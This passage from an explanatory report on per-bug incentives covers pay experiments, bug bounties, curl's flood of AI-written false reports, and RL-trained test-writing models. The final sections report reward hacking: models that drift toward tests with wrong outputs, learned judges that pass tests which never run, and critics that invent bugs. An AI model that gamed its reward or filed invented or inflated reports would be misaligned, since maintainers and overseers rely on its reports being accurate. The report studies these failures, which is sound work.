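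The researchers assigned each participant at random to one of three pay schemes:

- Flat: €30, whatever the participant found.
- Team: €25 + €2.50 × the average number of bugs found by the team.
- All-or-nothing: €20 + €30 if the participant found all three bugs − €0.20 × minutes spent − €1 × lines ticked.

The team scheme copied the combination that survey respondents chose most often, a fixed wage plus a bonus for company performance. The all-or-nothing scheme was meant to imitate the position of an unpaid open-source developer, who badly wants the program to work but gives up time for it. None of the schemes paid people individually for each bug.

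To compare the groups, the researchers used the F1 score, which combines bugs found, bugs missed and false alarms:

F1 = 2 × TP ÷ (2 × TP + FP + FN)

TP is the number of bugs the participant ticked, FP is the number of correct lines ticked by mistake, and FN is the number of bugs missed. The score runs from 0 to 1. Someone who ticks two of the three bugs and nothing else scores 4 ÷ 5, or 0.8. If they also tick four correct lines, the score falls to 4 ÷ 9, or 0.44. Ticking every line of a 40-line program would find all three bugs but score only 6 ÷ 43, or 0.14.

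The participants didn't know about this score. They knew only how they would be paid.

| Scheme | Participants | Mean F1 | Mean time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | 22 | 0.26 | 16 min 22 s |
| Team | 23 | 0.15 | 20 min 39 s |
| All-or-nothing | 22 | 0.16 | 12 min 25 s |

People on flat pay did best, although Bershadskyy and colleagues had predicted they would do worst. Average scores were low in every group, and the two groups with incentives scored little better than someone who ticked every line of a 40-line program.

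The differences in F1 were not statistically significant. The researchers tested whether scores were lower under flat pay, but they were higher, so the p-values were close to 1 (0.92 against the team scheme and 0.90 against all-or-nothing). Testing for the opposite effect would have given roughly 0.08 and 0.10, still above the usual threshold of 0.05 even before correcting for multiple tests. The two incentive schemes didn't differ significantly from each other either (p = 0.80).

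The researchers had hoped for 30 people per group but got fewer, so the experiment could reliably detect only very large effects, those above about 1.16 standard deviations. If scores are normally distributed, an effect of that size means the average member of one group beats about 88% of the other group. A bonus could have a much smaller effect that employers would still care about. The experiment therefore doesn't show that incentives have no effect, and it is weak evidence that they do harm.

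The clearest result was that the team group spent about eight minutes longer on the task than the all-or-nothing group, a significant difference after correction (p = 0.015). Neither group's time differed significantly from the flat group's. The comparison wasn't planned in advance, but the result fits the payment rules, since only the all-or-nothing group lost money by taking longer.

Participants who stayed longer also tended to score higher. Adjusting for time spent reduced the estimated gap between the all-or-nothing and flat groups from 0.144 to 0.054. Hurrying may therefore explain much of the all-or-nothing group's low score, although some people may have left early because they were making no progress.

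### Why the all-or-nothing scheme was a poor bargain

The payment formula may be another reason for the low score. Suppose a participant has found two of the bugs and has no idea where the third is. Ticking those two lines costs €2 and earns nothing, because the bonus requires all three. The participant would earn more by submitting a blank form, which scores zero. On average, people in this group ticked only 0.59 of the three bugs, but it is impossible to tell from this how many they noticed.

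It may not even have been worth looking for the bugs. In a pilot with other reviewers, three people each read the same program, which had three bugs, for about 12 minutes. Together they made four of the nine possible finds. If a reviewer had a four-in-nine chance of finding each bug, independently of the others, they would find all three about 9% of the time. The €30 bonus would then be worth about €2.60 on average, while 12 minutes and three ticks would cost €5.40. This calculation is rough, since a good reviewer who finds one bug is likely to find the others too. But for someone of average skill, the best plan was probably to submit a blank form immediately and collect almost €20.

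Most participants evidently didn't do this, and it cost them money. People earned €23.83 on average across all three groups. Everyone on flat pay received €30 and everyone in the team scheme was guaranteed at least €25, so the all-or-nothing group can't have averaged more than about €16.40.

This fits poorly with the economic models, which assume that people work out which action pays best. The students may have enjoyed the puzzle, felt obliged to try, or overestimated their chances. Bershadskyy and colleagues doubt that the students were indifferent to money, since the average payment for about 16 minutes' work was nearly twice what a student assistant at the university earned in an hour. They acknowledge that the scheme may have led some people not to try to find all the bugs.

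The team scheme had the opposite weakness, because each member's effort hardly affected their own pay. In a team of five, finding another bug would raise the team's average by a fifth of a bug and each member's pay by 50 cents. The researchers told participants that their pay would depend on how the others in the session did, so some may have thought their own result didn't count. False alarms didn't reduce pay, so a team whose members all ticked every line would have earned the maximum of €32.50 each.

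Even so, people in the team scheme spent the most time on the task. They also reported somewhat more worry and distress, which the researchers think may reflect social pressure. The groups were too small to confirm this, but if it is right, a team bonus can affect people through their colleagues' expectations even when the money is trivial.

### Paying for each item found

To test pay per bug directly, the researchers would have needed a fourth group, paid perhaps €10 for each planted bug. With no charge for false alarms, a participant could tick all 40 lines and collect €30 for the three planted bugs. A charge of €1 per tick would turn that into a €10 loss. Participants would still gain on average by ticking any line with more than a one-in-ten chance of being faulty, so an employer would have to set the charge according to how much of developers' time a false alarm takes up. Too high a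 charge would discourage testers from reporting bugs they are unsure about.

The closest comparison comes from outside software. In *Financial Incentives and the Performance of Crowds*, Mason and Watts (2009) hired people through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where workers do small tasks for small payments. They found that higher pay led people to do more work, but not better work. In an experiment with word puzzles, people paid for each completed puzzle did better work for less money than people paid for each word they found.

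Employers would struggle to pay testers for completing a job instead of for each bug, even if that worked better, because nobody can tell when a tester has found the last bug in a real program, whereas a completed puzzle is easy to recognise. Bershadskyy and colleagues could pay for a complete search only because they had planted the bugs themselves.

### What the laboratory leaves out

Planting the bugs also removed most of the opportunities for gaming. Because the researchers knew which three lines were faulty, participants couldn't contest a "by design" resolution, inflate a bug's severity or split one bug into two reports, as testers in a firm can.

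The participants also had no developer to make a deal with. They read code that somebody else had written and never had to repair it, so they could not collude as in the story of the Defect Black Market or hide bugs to protect a colleague. A more realistic experiment would pair people who write code with people who test it, let them talk, and vary whether a recorded bug earns the pair money or costs them money. The rule derived from Tirole's work predicts that the pairs would invent bugs in the first case and hide them in the second.

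Another problem is that short experiments tend to miss tricks that people need time to discover. The participants did one task, once, for about 15 minutes. In the black market story, the deals began only on the fourth day, and Hoffman's cases developed over several rounds of new rules. The students on the all-or-nothing scheme might well have learned to submit blank forms if they had done ten reviews and seen their earnings after each one.

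The experiment could also exaggerate the harm. The students had no reason to care whether a sorting program worked, and they would never meet anyone whose time they had wasted with a false alarm. An employed tester may care about the product and has to keep working with the same developers, so the students' effort is a poor guide to the internal motivation in Austin's model.

A firm could run a better test by randomly choosing which teams get a bug bonus and keeping the bonus in place for several months. It would need to judge the result by something other than the bug count, which the bonus would distort. It could plant a known number of bugs and see how many each team finds, provided the testers can't learn which ones were planted. It could also count the failures customers hit after release, although these take longer to appear and depend on how heavily people use the product.

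Bug bounty programmes, in which organisations pay outsiders to report security flaws, have some of the conditions that laboratory experiments lack. Hunters earn real money and can learn over months or years, and the organisation decides which reports to accept. But organisations rarely set rewards at random, so it is harder to separate the effect of a larger reward from other differences between programmes.

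## Data from bug bounty programmes

A bug bounty programme pays outsiders for reporting vulnerabilities, which are bugs that an attacker could use, for example, to read private data or take over a machine. Google, Microsoft and Mozilla run their own programmes, and platforms such as HackerOne and Bugcrowd run them for other organisations. By May 2016, programmes on HackerOne had led to more than 20,000 fixed vulnerabilities and paid $7.3 million, according to *Banishing Misaligned Incentives for Validating Reports in Bug-Bounty Platforms* (Laszka, Zhao and Grossklags, 2016). Bounties are the largest form of pay per bug in use, and researchers can analyse their records.

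Bug bounties differ from a tester's job in several ways. Bounty hunters get no salary, so a month of fruitless searching earns them nothing. They don't share an office with the developers. The organisation that pays them also decides whether each report is valid and how much it is worth. If two hunters find the same bug, usually only the first to report it gets paid, so a hunter who saves surplus bugs for a lean week, as the Microsoft tester planned to, risks losing the payment.

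### Google raises its rewards

The best evidence that paying per bug can work comes from *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties* (Wang, Banchio and colleagues, 2025), a study by researchers affiliated with Google. Rewards in Google's main programme had barely changed since 2013 when the company raised them in July 2024. The maximum for bugs in the most sensitive systems (Tier 0) rose from $31,337 to $101,010, while rewards for the lowest tier stayed the same.

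Wang and colleagues compared the 18 months before the change with the six months after it. They counted bugs instead of reports. Google's engineers had already set aside reports that revealed no vulnerability and merged those with the same underlying cause, so defect splitting could not inflate the figures. The researchers also excluded bugs from special events and grants, which left 957 bugs from 487 people.

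They measured the response as an elasticity, the percentage change in the number of bugs divided by the percentage change in the average payment per bug. The before-and-after figures for all bugs and the rise in their average payment are approximations derived from other numbers in the study.

| Type of bug | Per month before | Per month after | Rise in average payment | Elasticity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
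| All | about 37 | about 50 | about 170% | 0.21 |
| Tier 0 | 0.33 | 3.33 | 124% | 7.24 |
| High merit | 1.50 | 5.66 | 128% | 2.16 |

An elasticity of 0.21 means that doubling the payments would bring in about 20% more bugs. Google was therefore paying more than three times as much per month for about a third more bugs, which seems poor value overall. The return looks much better in the top tier, Tier 0, where hunters found 20 bugs in six months after finding only six in the previous 18. Google's monthly spending on Tier 0 bugs rose by about $53,000 for three extra bugs a month, or less than $18,000 each. Google's reviewers label exceptional reports "high merit", so the quality of the best reports didn't fall either.

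The increase in total bugs is less certain. The total rose by 12.94 bugs a month, with a 95% confidence interval from 3.86 to 22.02, but the rise fell just short of significance in tests that allowed for existing trends. In October 2024 Google also launched a separate programme for its cloud products, with its own publicity. When the researchers removed all cloud bugs, about 40% of the earlier total, the overall increase disappeared, but the increases in Tier 0 and high-merit bugs remained. A large grant that drew top hunters away in December may have hidden some of the overall increase.

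Even those increases are somewhat uncertain. Because there were only six Tier 0 bugs in the earlier period, the elasticity could be anywhere from about 2 to 32. Google redefined the top column of its reward table at the same time, so some of the Tier 0 increase could come from a change in labelling, though that wouldn't explain the increase in high-merit reports. Bugs that reviewers rated high or critical severity also became more common, but their share of the total didn't rise significantly. Average payments are also a noisy measure. In two other Google programmes, the average payment rose by 76% even though the reward tables hadn't changed, presumably because different bugs happened to come in.

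Wang and colleagues also looked at who found the extra bugs. Veterans, who had reported to the programme before the change, found fewer bugs in total than they had earlier, though some decline is normal because hunters leave over time. But they found more Tier 0 and high-merit bugs, so the new rewards seem to have redirected their effort. The number of newcomers hardly changed, and the vast majority of newcomers never find a bug, but a small group of them was unusually productive after the change. Some of this group may have come from other companies' programmes, in which case part of Google's gain was a loss for those companies.

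The veterans shifted their effort towards the task whose reward had risen, as Holmstrom and Milgrom's model predicts. Osterman's colleagues had wondered whether giving serious bugs more weight would help, and at Google it apparently did. The hunters didn't grade their own bugs, which must have made this easier.

Google didn't choose at random when or where to raise rewards, and the researchers had no data on how many bugs there were to find. Six months is also a short time for hunters to learn new tricks. The study doesn't measure the effort spent reading reports that yield no bugs, although most of the reports Google receives yield none.

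### Why hunters don't check their reports

Invalid reports are a problem on the large platforms too. Laszka and colleagues define them as spam, false alarms and reports on matters outside a programme's rules. On Bugcrowd's public programmes, 34.5% of submissions between January 2013 and June 2015 were invalid. On HackerOne, the figure was 54% before the company began to address the problem in 2015. The definition excludes duplicates, which take up reviewers' time even when the bug is real.

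Their explanation is that the hunter pays for checking a report and the organisation pays for not checking it. In their model, a hunter spends t hours searching and v hours checking what turns up. The search produces D(t) suspected bugs, and a fraction Φ of them are real. The organisation pays b for each real bug, and the hunter could use the time for something else worth W an hour:

Hunter's gain = b × Φ × D(t) − W × (t + v)

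Checking adds to the cost but not to the income, so the hunter's best choice of v is zero.

Suppose a hunter has ten suspected bugs, two of them real. The bounty is $500, each suspicion takes an hour to check, and the hunter's time is worth $30 an hour. Reporting all ten earns $1,000 and leaves the organisation to find out that eight are false alarms. Checking them first and reporting only the two real ones also earns $1,000, but takes $300 worth of the hunter's time.

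Laszka and colleagues examined three remedies, two of which HackerOne already offered:

- An accuracy threshold admits only hunters who keep a minimum share of valid reports. If half must be valid, the hunter in the example has to check at least seven or eight of the ten suspicions.
- A rate limit caps the number of reports a hunter can send in a given period. A hunter with more suspicions than slots has a reason to check which ones deserve a slot.
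- A validation reward pays hunters for accuracy. In the version they analysed, the organisation raises the bounty but deducts a charge for each invalid report. Each check in the example has an 80% chance of avoiding the charge, so checking pays once the charge exceeds $37.50.

They then calculated how much each remedy could increase the organisation's net gain, which is the value of the valid reports minus the bounties and the cost of reading every report. They ran the calculation once with identical hunters and once with a second group who were worse at checking.

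| Remedy | Best improvement, identical hunters | Best improvement, mixed hunters |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy threshold | 70% | 31% |
| Rate limit | 55% | 13% |
| Validation reward | 69% | 52% |

For a mixed group of bug hunters, the validation reward works best because each hunter can decide how much checking is worthwhile, whereas an accuracy threshold holds everyone to the same standard. The rate limit is the easiest to get wrong, since a strict limit blocks reports of real bugs and a loose one has no effect.

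These percentages come from invented inputs, such as a valid report being worth ten times the cost of reading one, so the ranking is more useful than their sizes. All three remedies can also drive hunters away if the bounty is low. With a bounty of $100 and a charge of $37.50, the hunter in the example would lose an average of $10 per suspicion, whether or not they checked it, and would do better to stop hunting.

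Losing hunters matters because different people find different bugs. Laszka and colleagues cite an experiment in which 30 people reviewed a small web application with seven vulnerabilities. Nobody found all seven, but a random half of the group would together have found them all about 95% of the time. HackerOne reported that its measures cut invalid reports to around 25%. That is a large improvement, but the figure doesn't count the valid reports that the same measures kept out.

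### Cheating by hunters and by buyers

*Bug Auctions* (Ozment, 2004), written before most of today's programmes existed, examines a proposal by the computer scientist Stuart Schechter for a reward that rises until someone claims it and then drops back to its starting value. A reward that starts at $100 and rises by a dollar an hour would reach $436 after two weeks without a claim. A tester who waits gets more money but risks getting nothing if someone else reports the same bug first. A high unclaimed reward would also be a sign that the product was hard to break into.

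Ozment thought Schechter had played down two ways for testers to cheat. One was to report a vulnerability, collect the reward, and then sell the details to criminals, who could use them until the producer released a fix. Ozment proposed withholding part of the reward if anyone exploited the bug in the meantime, though this deters only testers who would earn less from the sale than they would lose.

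The other risk is collusion. Testers could agree to hold their reports until the reward had risen. Keeping the number of testers secret makes this harder, because no group can be sure that it includes everyone. More seriously, an engineer working on the product could plant subtle vulnerabilities for an outside tester to report, and the two could split the money. Ozment suggested rewarding engineers for quality, threatening legal penalties, and having security staff pose as testers who offer engineers such a deal. He didn't think these measures would remove the risk.

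The rule drawn from Tirole's work implies the same risk. If the firm pays the hunter for a bug but doesn't penalise the developer, the two can plant a bug and share the whole bounty, which could be $101,010 at Google's new maximum. The developer would risk a career and perhaps prosecution, however, and Ozment described the plot as a possibility without citing a case.

Producers can cheat too. Ozment listed five ways:

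- refusing to pay, by falsely claiming that someone else had reported the bug first
- releasing an attack that uses the bug, so as to pay the reduced reward
- ending the auction early
- resetting a reward that had grown large
- advertising a falsely high opening reward to attract testers

His main defence was a trusted third party who would judge the reports, rank their severity and hold the promised money. Google's programme has no such third party, since its own reviewers set the final payments. The main protection against underpayment is probably that hunters can take their skills elsewhere.

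### AI-written reports and the end of curl's bounty

curl is an open-source program and library for transferring data, with perhaps 30 billion installations in phones, cars, televisions and servers. It opened a bounty in April 2019. After five and a half years, its founder, Daniel Stenberg, counted 477 reports. About 15% described real vulnerabilities, 19% described ordinary bugs, and 65% described no bug at all. The programme had paid $84,260 for 69 vulnerabilities. A single hunter had found 25 of them, so here too a few productive people made much of the difference. Stenberg called the bounty an undisputed success.

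An outside fund, the Internet Bug Bounty, paid these rewards and gave curl a further 20% for each one, so both sides gained from every accepted report, as they did in the story of the Defect Black Market. There is no sign that curl's maintainers took advantage of this, and they rejected most of the reports they received. The money was small compared with the work and embarrassment each vulnerability caused.

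At that point bad reports were tolerable, because the worst took only minutes to dismiss. Long, plausible ones were harder to deal with, and language models made those easy to produce. By July 2025 about 20% of submissions were what Stenberg calls AI slop, and only around 5% of the year's reports had identified genuine vulnerabilities. Each report occupied three or four people for at least half an hour, and sometimes for three hours. If the average was three people for an hour each, the team spent about 60 person-hours reading reports for every genuine vulnerability, compared with about 20 in the earlier years.

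Stenberg tried to discourage careless reporters. According to LWN, a news site covering Linux and open-source software, he made reporters declare whether they had used AI. This worked for three or four reports before people stopped admitting it. He banned offenders, but they could return the next day with new accounts. Public shaming helped a little. HackerOne lowers a hunter's reputation for invalid reports, but this also matters little to someone who can open a new account. The accuracy threshold and the validation reward in Laszka and colleagues' model depend on the hunter having a record worth protecting.

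Several people suggested charging a fee to submit a report, perhaps with a refund for good ones. Schechter had proposed something similar for his market. Stenberg objected that international payments would be burdensome to manage and that a fee would deter some people with real findings.

Daniel Stenberg ended curl's bug bounty on 31 January 2026, after 87 confirmed vulnerabilities and more than $100,000 in rewards. In his blog post *The end of the curl bug-bounty*, he said he wanted to remove the incentive for "submitting made up lies". The project said in a notice, quoted in TechRadar's *Curl will stop bug bounties program due to avalanche of AI slop*, that bounties gave people "too strong incentives" to invent problems.

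Money was probably only part of the cause. Stenberg thought many of the reporters sincerely believed what their AI tools had told them. HackerOne's figures showed no meaningful rise in reports over the same year at other open-source projects with bounties, including Ruby, Node and Rails. Hunters had the same AI tools there, so something else must have drawn people to curl, though Stenberg didn't know what.

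Reports fell in February, but curl had moved from HackerOne to GitHub on the day the payments stopped, and Stenberg warned that the move might explain the drop. On 1 March he went back to HackerOne, still without paying for reports. Reports then came in faster than ever, and most of them were good. In *High-Quality Chaos* (April 2026) he said that slop was no longer a problem. According to daily.dev's summary of the post, 15 to 16% of reports were confirmed as vulnerabilities, up from less than 5% in 2025. By late May, he wrote in *The pressure*, curl was receiving more than one report a day, double the rate of 2025. More than twenty other open-source projects told him they saw the same trend.

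When a reader asked what he had done to improve the reports, Stenberg replied, "we changed nothing, the tooling changed". The improvement came after curl returned to HackerOne and affected many projects at once, which supports his explanation. Better models have therefore raised the share of curl's reports that describe real vulnerabilities to roughly its level before the slop, but curl now receives several times as many reports.

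Laszka and colleagues' model may explain this. Earlier language models made it easy to come up with a suspected bug but no easier to check whether it was real. The newer tools often supply a reproducer, a small program that triggers the bug and so proves that it exists. Stenberg says writing one used to be a complicated part of a reporter's work and now takes "just a prompt or two". When checking takes almost no effort, even a hunter who cares only about money has little reason to skip it.

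In the model, however, hunters do not search at all when the bounty is zero, yet curl received more reports after it stopped paying than it ever had while paying. People evidently had other motives, such as gaining public credit, practising, demonstrating their AI tools, or making curl safer. This doesn't prove that the bounty was useless, because the tools improved within weeks of the last payment and nobody can say how many reports curl would have received in 2026 if it had still been paying.

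Even good reports tend to exaggerate how serious a bug is. In November 2026 a scanning service run by the AI company Anthropic sent curl 45 claimed vulnerabilities. As Stenberg reports in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, the team confirmed five of them and classed 36 as ordinary bugs. Three more were not bugs, and the last had the problem backwards, and its suggested fix would have created the vulnerability it warned about. The scanner would therefore have scored 41 out of 45 if all real faults counted, but only five if they had to be vulnerabilities. The team had recently raised its standard for the lowest severity level, which made the second score look worse. The same service had also led to the discovery of curl's most serious vulnerability in years, reported in September.

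By then, curl's maintainers had more reports than they had time to handle. They refused all vulnerability reports in July 2026 to get some rest, and since 26 October they have asked people to file the less serious ones in public, partly so that others can help. The Internet Bug Bounty had paused its payouts by April, which Stenberg linked to the same surge in reports. Bounties pay people to find bugs, which AI has made the easy part of the work. Someone still has to judge each report and fix the code, and curl's bounty did not pay hunters for either task.

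### What carries over to employed testers

The bounty data support the practitioners' complaints about padding. Kaner only predicted padding, but HackerOne's 54% and curl's 65% measure something similar. Both figures are probably higher than an employer would see, because a bounty hunter, unlike an employed tester, can disappear after submitting a bad report.

Osterman made up his arguments over "by design", but Stenberg describes similar ones that really happened. Hunters normally rate a bug several degrees more serious than curl's team does. Some argue over the label on a rejected report, because "not applicable" lowers their reputation and "informative" doesn't. In one post, Stenberg describes a reporter who wanted an entry in CVE, the public catalogue of vulnerabilities, for a bug that curl considered harmless in practice. The reporter appealed to the organisation that oversees the catalogue,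 which took from February to June 2026 to side with curl. The bounty was still running when the report first came in, so either money or credit could have been the motive.

Experienced hunters in Google's programme turned to harder bugs when those paid much better, which suggests that paying by the bug doesn't always draw people to trivial ones. An employer would find this difficult to copy. Google could offer six figures for a single bug because it paid nothing to hunters who found none, whereas an employer pays a tester's salary either way. Google also had specialists to grade each bug, and as far as the study shows, nobody's bonus depended on the grades.

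These data don't cover most of the behaviour that Hoffman described. Bounty hunters rarely write the code they search, so they have no bugs of their own to hide and no easy way to plant one. They also have no open bug count to keep down before a release, and no junior colleagues whose training they might neglect. If a hunter and an engineer colluded to plant a bug, as Ozment feared, it would be a real vulnerability with a valid report, and Wang and colleagues would have counted it as a success.

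## Training models to write tests that catch failures

Researchers who train language models to write tests also reward them for finding bugs, but with a score instead of money. They usually use reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times, a program scores each attempt, and training makes the kinds of attempt that score well more likely. In most of the systems described here, the model writes perhaps eight answers to the same task, and training reinforces those that score above the group's average.

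If a worthless kind of test scores well, the model will write more tests of that kind, even if it doesn't understand the score or intend to cheat. The students in the Magdeburg experiment had one attempt and about 15 minutes to find a trick, but a model in training makes many thousands of attempts.

### Counting failures

A unit test gives one part of a program an input and states the output it should produce. The simplest way to reward a test-writing model is to run its tests on a buggy program and count how many fail. But a failed test, like a bug report, can be mistaken, and this method also rewards tests that fail because they state the wrong output.

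Suppose a model writes 100 tests with wrong expected outputs, such as 5 for 2 + 2. Every program fails all of them, so the model's answer scores 100. Another answer contains 100 correct tests, 20 of which expose the bug, and scores 20. Training on the number of failed tests would favour the useless answer.

Researchers usually fix this with a reference solution, a program they take to be correct. A test earns credit only if the reference solution passes it and the buggy program fails it, so the two scores become 0 and 20. This check serves the same purpose as bug triage in a firm, but it can be automated and nobody's bonus depends on the result.

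Liu, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *HarnessLLM*, built this check into the reward. Their model writes a small program that generates inputs and checks the outputs, and each answer earns one of three amounts:

- 1 if the reference solution passes and the buggy program fails
- 0.1 if the answer misses that standard, but its inputs are all valid and at least one makes the two programs give different outputs
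- 0 otherwise.

They say the check stops the model from earning rewards with arbitrary invalid tests. They used it from the start, so their results don't show how a model would behave without it. With the check in place, the share of a small model's answers that the reference solution failed fell from 46.9% to 19.1% during reinforcement learning, measured on problems from the programming site Codeforces. The share that correctly exposed the bug rose from 46.0% to 74.4%.

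Models write many invalid tests even when no reward encourages it. In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026), a language model wrote tests meant to reject faulty repairs to open-source projects. Of the 105 tests that gave a clear result, 65 failed on the project's accepted fix. The mistakes included a wrong import path and a test that expected the opposite of the documented behaviour. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) describes a similar check for whole projects, in which tests must fail on the buggy version and pass on the fixed one.

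The reference solution can also be wrong, or be only one of several acceptable solutions. Rajan compared a trained model's repairs with the intended fixes and found 15 harmless differences in which the model had followed the problem description more closely than the intended fix did. A test-writing model could exploit this by testing an accidental detail of the reference solution, such as the order of its results. The test would pass on the reference and fail on the buggy program for a reason unrelated to the bug. This risk is inferred from the human cases, in which testers reported bugs against behaviour that nobody had specified.

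### Hard inputs and correct outputs

A useful test needs an input that exposes the bug and a correct expected output. *Learning to Generate Unit Tests for Automated Debugging* (Prasad, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues, 2025) measured the two separately. One of its examples is a function that should find the next palindrome, a number that reads the same backwards, but works only for multiples of 10. A test with the input 120 and the expected output 121 is correct, but the faulty function passes it. A test with the input 123 exposes the bug if its expected output is the right answer, 131.

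If x is the input, y the expected output, f the buggy program and g the reference solution, the measures are:

- attack rate: how often f(x) ≠ g(x)
- output accuracy: how often y = g(x)
- joint score: how often both are true.

Prasad and colleagues compared three ways of producing tests. In the first, a model wrote any valid test for a problem. In the second, it saw the buggy program and tried to write a test that the program would fail. The third, UTGen, trained the model before it wrote tests. The researchers took coding problems with known solutions, had a model introduce errors, and kept inputs for which the original and altered programs gave different outputs. They ran the original program to get the correct outputs, then trained the model to imitate the resulting tests. UTGen uses no reinforcement learning, so the model had no score to game.

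The hardest benchmark had 170 faulty programs that each passed between 50% and 95% of their existing tests. These are the results for two sizes of the open model Qwen2.5, with about 7 billion and 32 billion parameters:

| Model | Method | Attack rate | Output accuracy | Joint score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | Any valid test | 26.3% | 57.3% | 13.5% |
| 7B | Asked for a failing test | 39.8% | 40.8% | 14.7% |
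| 7B | UTGen | 42.0% | 58.0% | 20.2% |
| 32B | Any valid test | 25.3% | 47.3% | 11.4% |
| 32B | Asked for a failing test | 52.0% | 48.4% | 29.4% |
| 32B | UTGen | 56.1% | 59.2% | 34.7% |

When the researchers asked the smaller model for failing tests, it found many more revealing inputs but got so many outputs wrong that the joint score barely changed. Inputs that break a program are often edge cases, whose correct outputs are also harder for the model to work out.

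Prasad and colleagues present this as a strong trade-off in models without the training, but the trade-off seems to depend on the model's ability. The larger model doubled its attack rate without losing accuracy, and so did OpenAI's GPT-4o. The table also shows that after UTGen training, 48% of the smaller model's bug-exposing tests had the right output, compared with 65% of its other tests. For the larger model, the figures were 62% and 56%.

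Tests with wrong expected outputs do damage when another model uses them to repair code. On 325 faulty programs, the 7B model repaired 37.5% using tests from UTGen and 34.8% using tests written without seeing the buggy code. In both cases, it worked out each expected output eight times and took the most common answer. Without that vote, the repair rates fell to 26.2% and 30.8%, so the tests aimed at bugs became the worse choice. Similarly, a firm that pays for bold bug reports without checking them could get worse results than it would from more cautious reports.

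### Changing the reward in ATGen

Li, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *ATGEN*, used reinforcement learning where Prasad and colleagues had used imitation. Their reward has three parts:

R = w₁ × accuracy + w₂ × attack + w₃ × format

- Accuracy pays for an expected output that matches the reference solution.
- Attack pays if the buggy program fails the test, but only when the expected output is correct.
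- Format pays for setting out the reasoning and the answer in the required way.

The three weights (w₁, w₂ and w₃) are equal. The researchers took 3,000 programming problems and used OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini to write faulty solutions, producing 16,822 examples for training and 911 for evaluation.

The researchers also made the bugs harder as training went on. When the model could already expose a bug, GPT-4o-mini made up to ten new attempts at the same problem. The researchers looked for an attempt that passed the model's latest test but failed the human-written ones, and used it as the next example. They preferred ordinary failed attempts to deliberate bugs, because a model trained on deliberate bugs might learn to detect only artificial flaws. GPT-4o-mini was not trained in this process, whereas systems such as UTRL and CURE train both models.

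Before reinforcement learning, the 7B model produced a usable test, with an input that reveals the bug and a correct output, 14.4% of the time. Training on the fixed set of bugs raised this to 34.0%, and the harder bugs raised it to 37.0%, so most of the gain came from rewarding usable tests. On the same problems, the UTGen model of the same size produced usable tests 16.2% of the time, and GPT-4-turbo 23.4%.

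Li and colleagues also tried different rewards on the version with fixed bugs:

| What the reward paid for | Output accuracy | Revealing inputs | Usable tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct outputs, and revealing inputs even if the output was wrong | 44.7% | 62.6% | 30.1% |
| Usable tests only | 67.7% | 47.5% | 29.7% |
| All three | 65.6% | 47.1% | 30.3% |

The first row shows a distortion that researchers observed in training. The model could get some reward for an input that revealed a bug without working out the correct output, and it shifted towards doing so, as Holmstrom and Milgrom's model predicts. The share of usable tests hardly changed, but 55% of the tests had wrong expected outputs, compared with 32% when only usable tests were rewarded. Anyone investigating the failures would have found more false alarms and no more real bugs.

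A model can improve on the measure used to train it without becoming more useful, so Li and colleagues also used the tests to choose the best of several candidate programs. With ten tests per problem, the program chosen using ATGen's tests was correct 35.0% of the time, compared with 30.7% for UTGen and an upper limit of 38.3% for human experts. ATGen's higher score on the training measure therefore reflected at least some real ability.

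### Judging tests without running them

Running every test is slow, especially if researchers also want to know which of many deliberately altered programs each test would catch. In *RM-RF*, Bruches, Grebenkin and colleagues (2026) trained a model to predict the results from the text of the program and its tests. It predicts whether the tests will still run successfully with a new one added, whether the new test will exercise more of the program, and whether it will catch more of the altered versions.

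The dataset contained 22,285 examples in Java, Python and Go, with the true answers obtained by running the tests. The best version, based on a 7B Qwen model, averaged an F1 score of 0.69 across the three predictions. A larger version made predictions for all the samples in under three hours, whereas building and running the projects took several days.

The researchers also compared RM-RF's estimates with the results of running tests written by six other models. They called a test useful if it ran correctly and improved either of the other two measures. RM-RF predicted that 33% of GPT-5's tests would be useful, and 36% were. Its estimates for GPT-5 were less accurate by language, far too low for Go (41% instead of 67%) and far too high for Java (27% instead of 7%). For Gemini 2.5 Flash, RM-RF predicted that 27% of the tests would be useful, but only 8% were, so at least 70% of the tests it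 rated useful were not.

RM-RF is a model that judges tests by reading them instead of running them. Bruches and colleagues suggest using it as a reward but had not yet tried this, so any gaming of it is an inference. RM-RF can give a test that only looks as if it works the same reward as one that does, whereas running the tests would reveal the difference. It had particular trouble noticing missing dependencies, the other software a test needs to run. A test-writing model could therefore be rewarded for tests that never run, and training would then produce more of them.

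Rajan measured a similar weakness in a language model that judged whether new tests would block a faulty repair. Of the 61 favourable verdicts that could be checked by running the tests, 30 were wrong. After Rajan screened out tests that failed on the accepted fix, 16 of 42 were still wrong, and in each case the faulty repair also passed the test. Without screening, the judge reported that the new tests had closed the loophole in seven of eight tasks, but running them confirmed only one. The judge made these mistakes even though the model that wrote the tests had not been trained against it. Such training could make them more common.

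*Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (Masud, Wasi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 50 papers, recommends basing rewards on running the code wherever possible and warns that learned judges may drift as models change. One design in the survey uses a learned judge only after the code has passed its tests, so a model can still fool the judge but gets no reward for code that fails its tests.

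Even running the tests wouldn't catch every problem with RM-RF's targets. RM-RF treats tests as correct if they run without errors on the existing program. If the program has a bug, a test that expects the buggy output meets this standard, while one that expects the right output fails. Some of Hoffman's testers knowingly rewrote tests to expect a wrong result. A model could end up writing such tests with no information to show that the result was wrong.

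### Critics that invent bugs

A reviewer can also describe a bug in words, but running a program isn't enough to check the description. OpenAI trained a model called CriticGPT to write such descriptions, as McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues report in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024). The company paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT and explain each one. The contractors then ranked several critiques of the altered code. OpenAI trained a reward model to predict their rankings and trained CriticGPT on the reward model's scores.

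Contractors were instructed to prefer critiques that were accurate, complete and concise, and to mark down nitpicks, so this reward wasn't a bug count. CriticGPT caught many more of the inserted bugs than experienced contractors who spent a median of about 50 minutes on each review. On bugs that ChatGPT had made itself, raters preferred the model's critiques to human ones 63% of the time.

The researchers also found that a critique with more claims was more likely to include the real bug, and more likely to include a nitpick or an invented one. They could adjust this balance when the critic was choosing among 28 possible critiques:

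score = reward model's score + length modifier × number of comments

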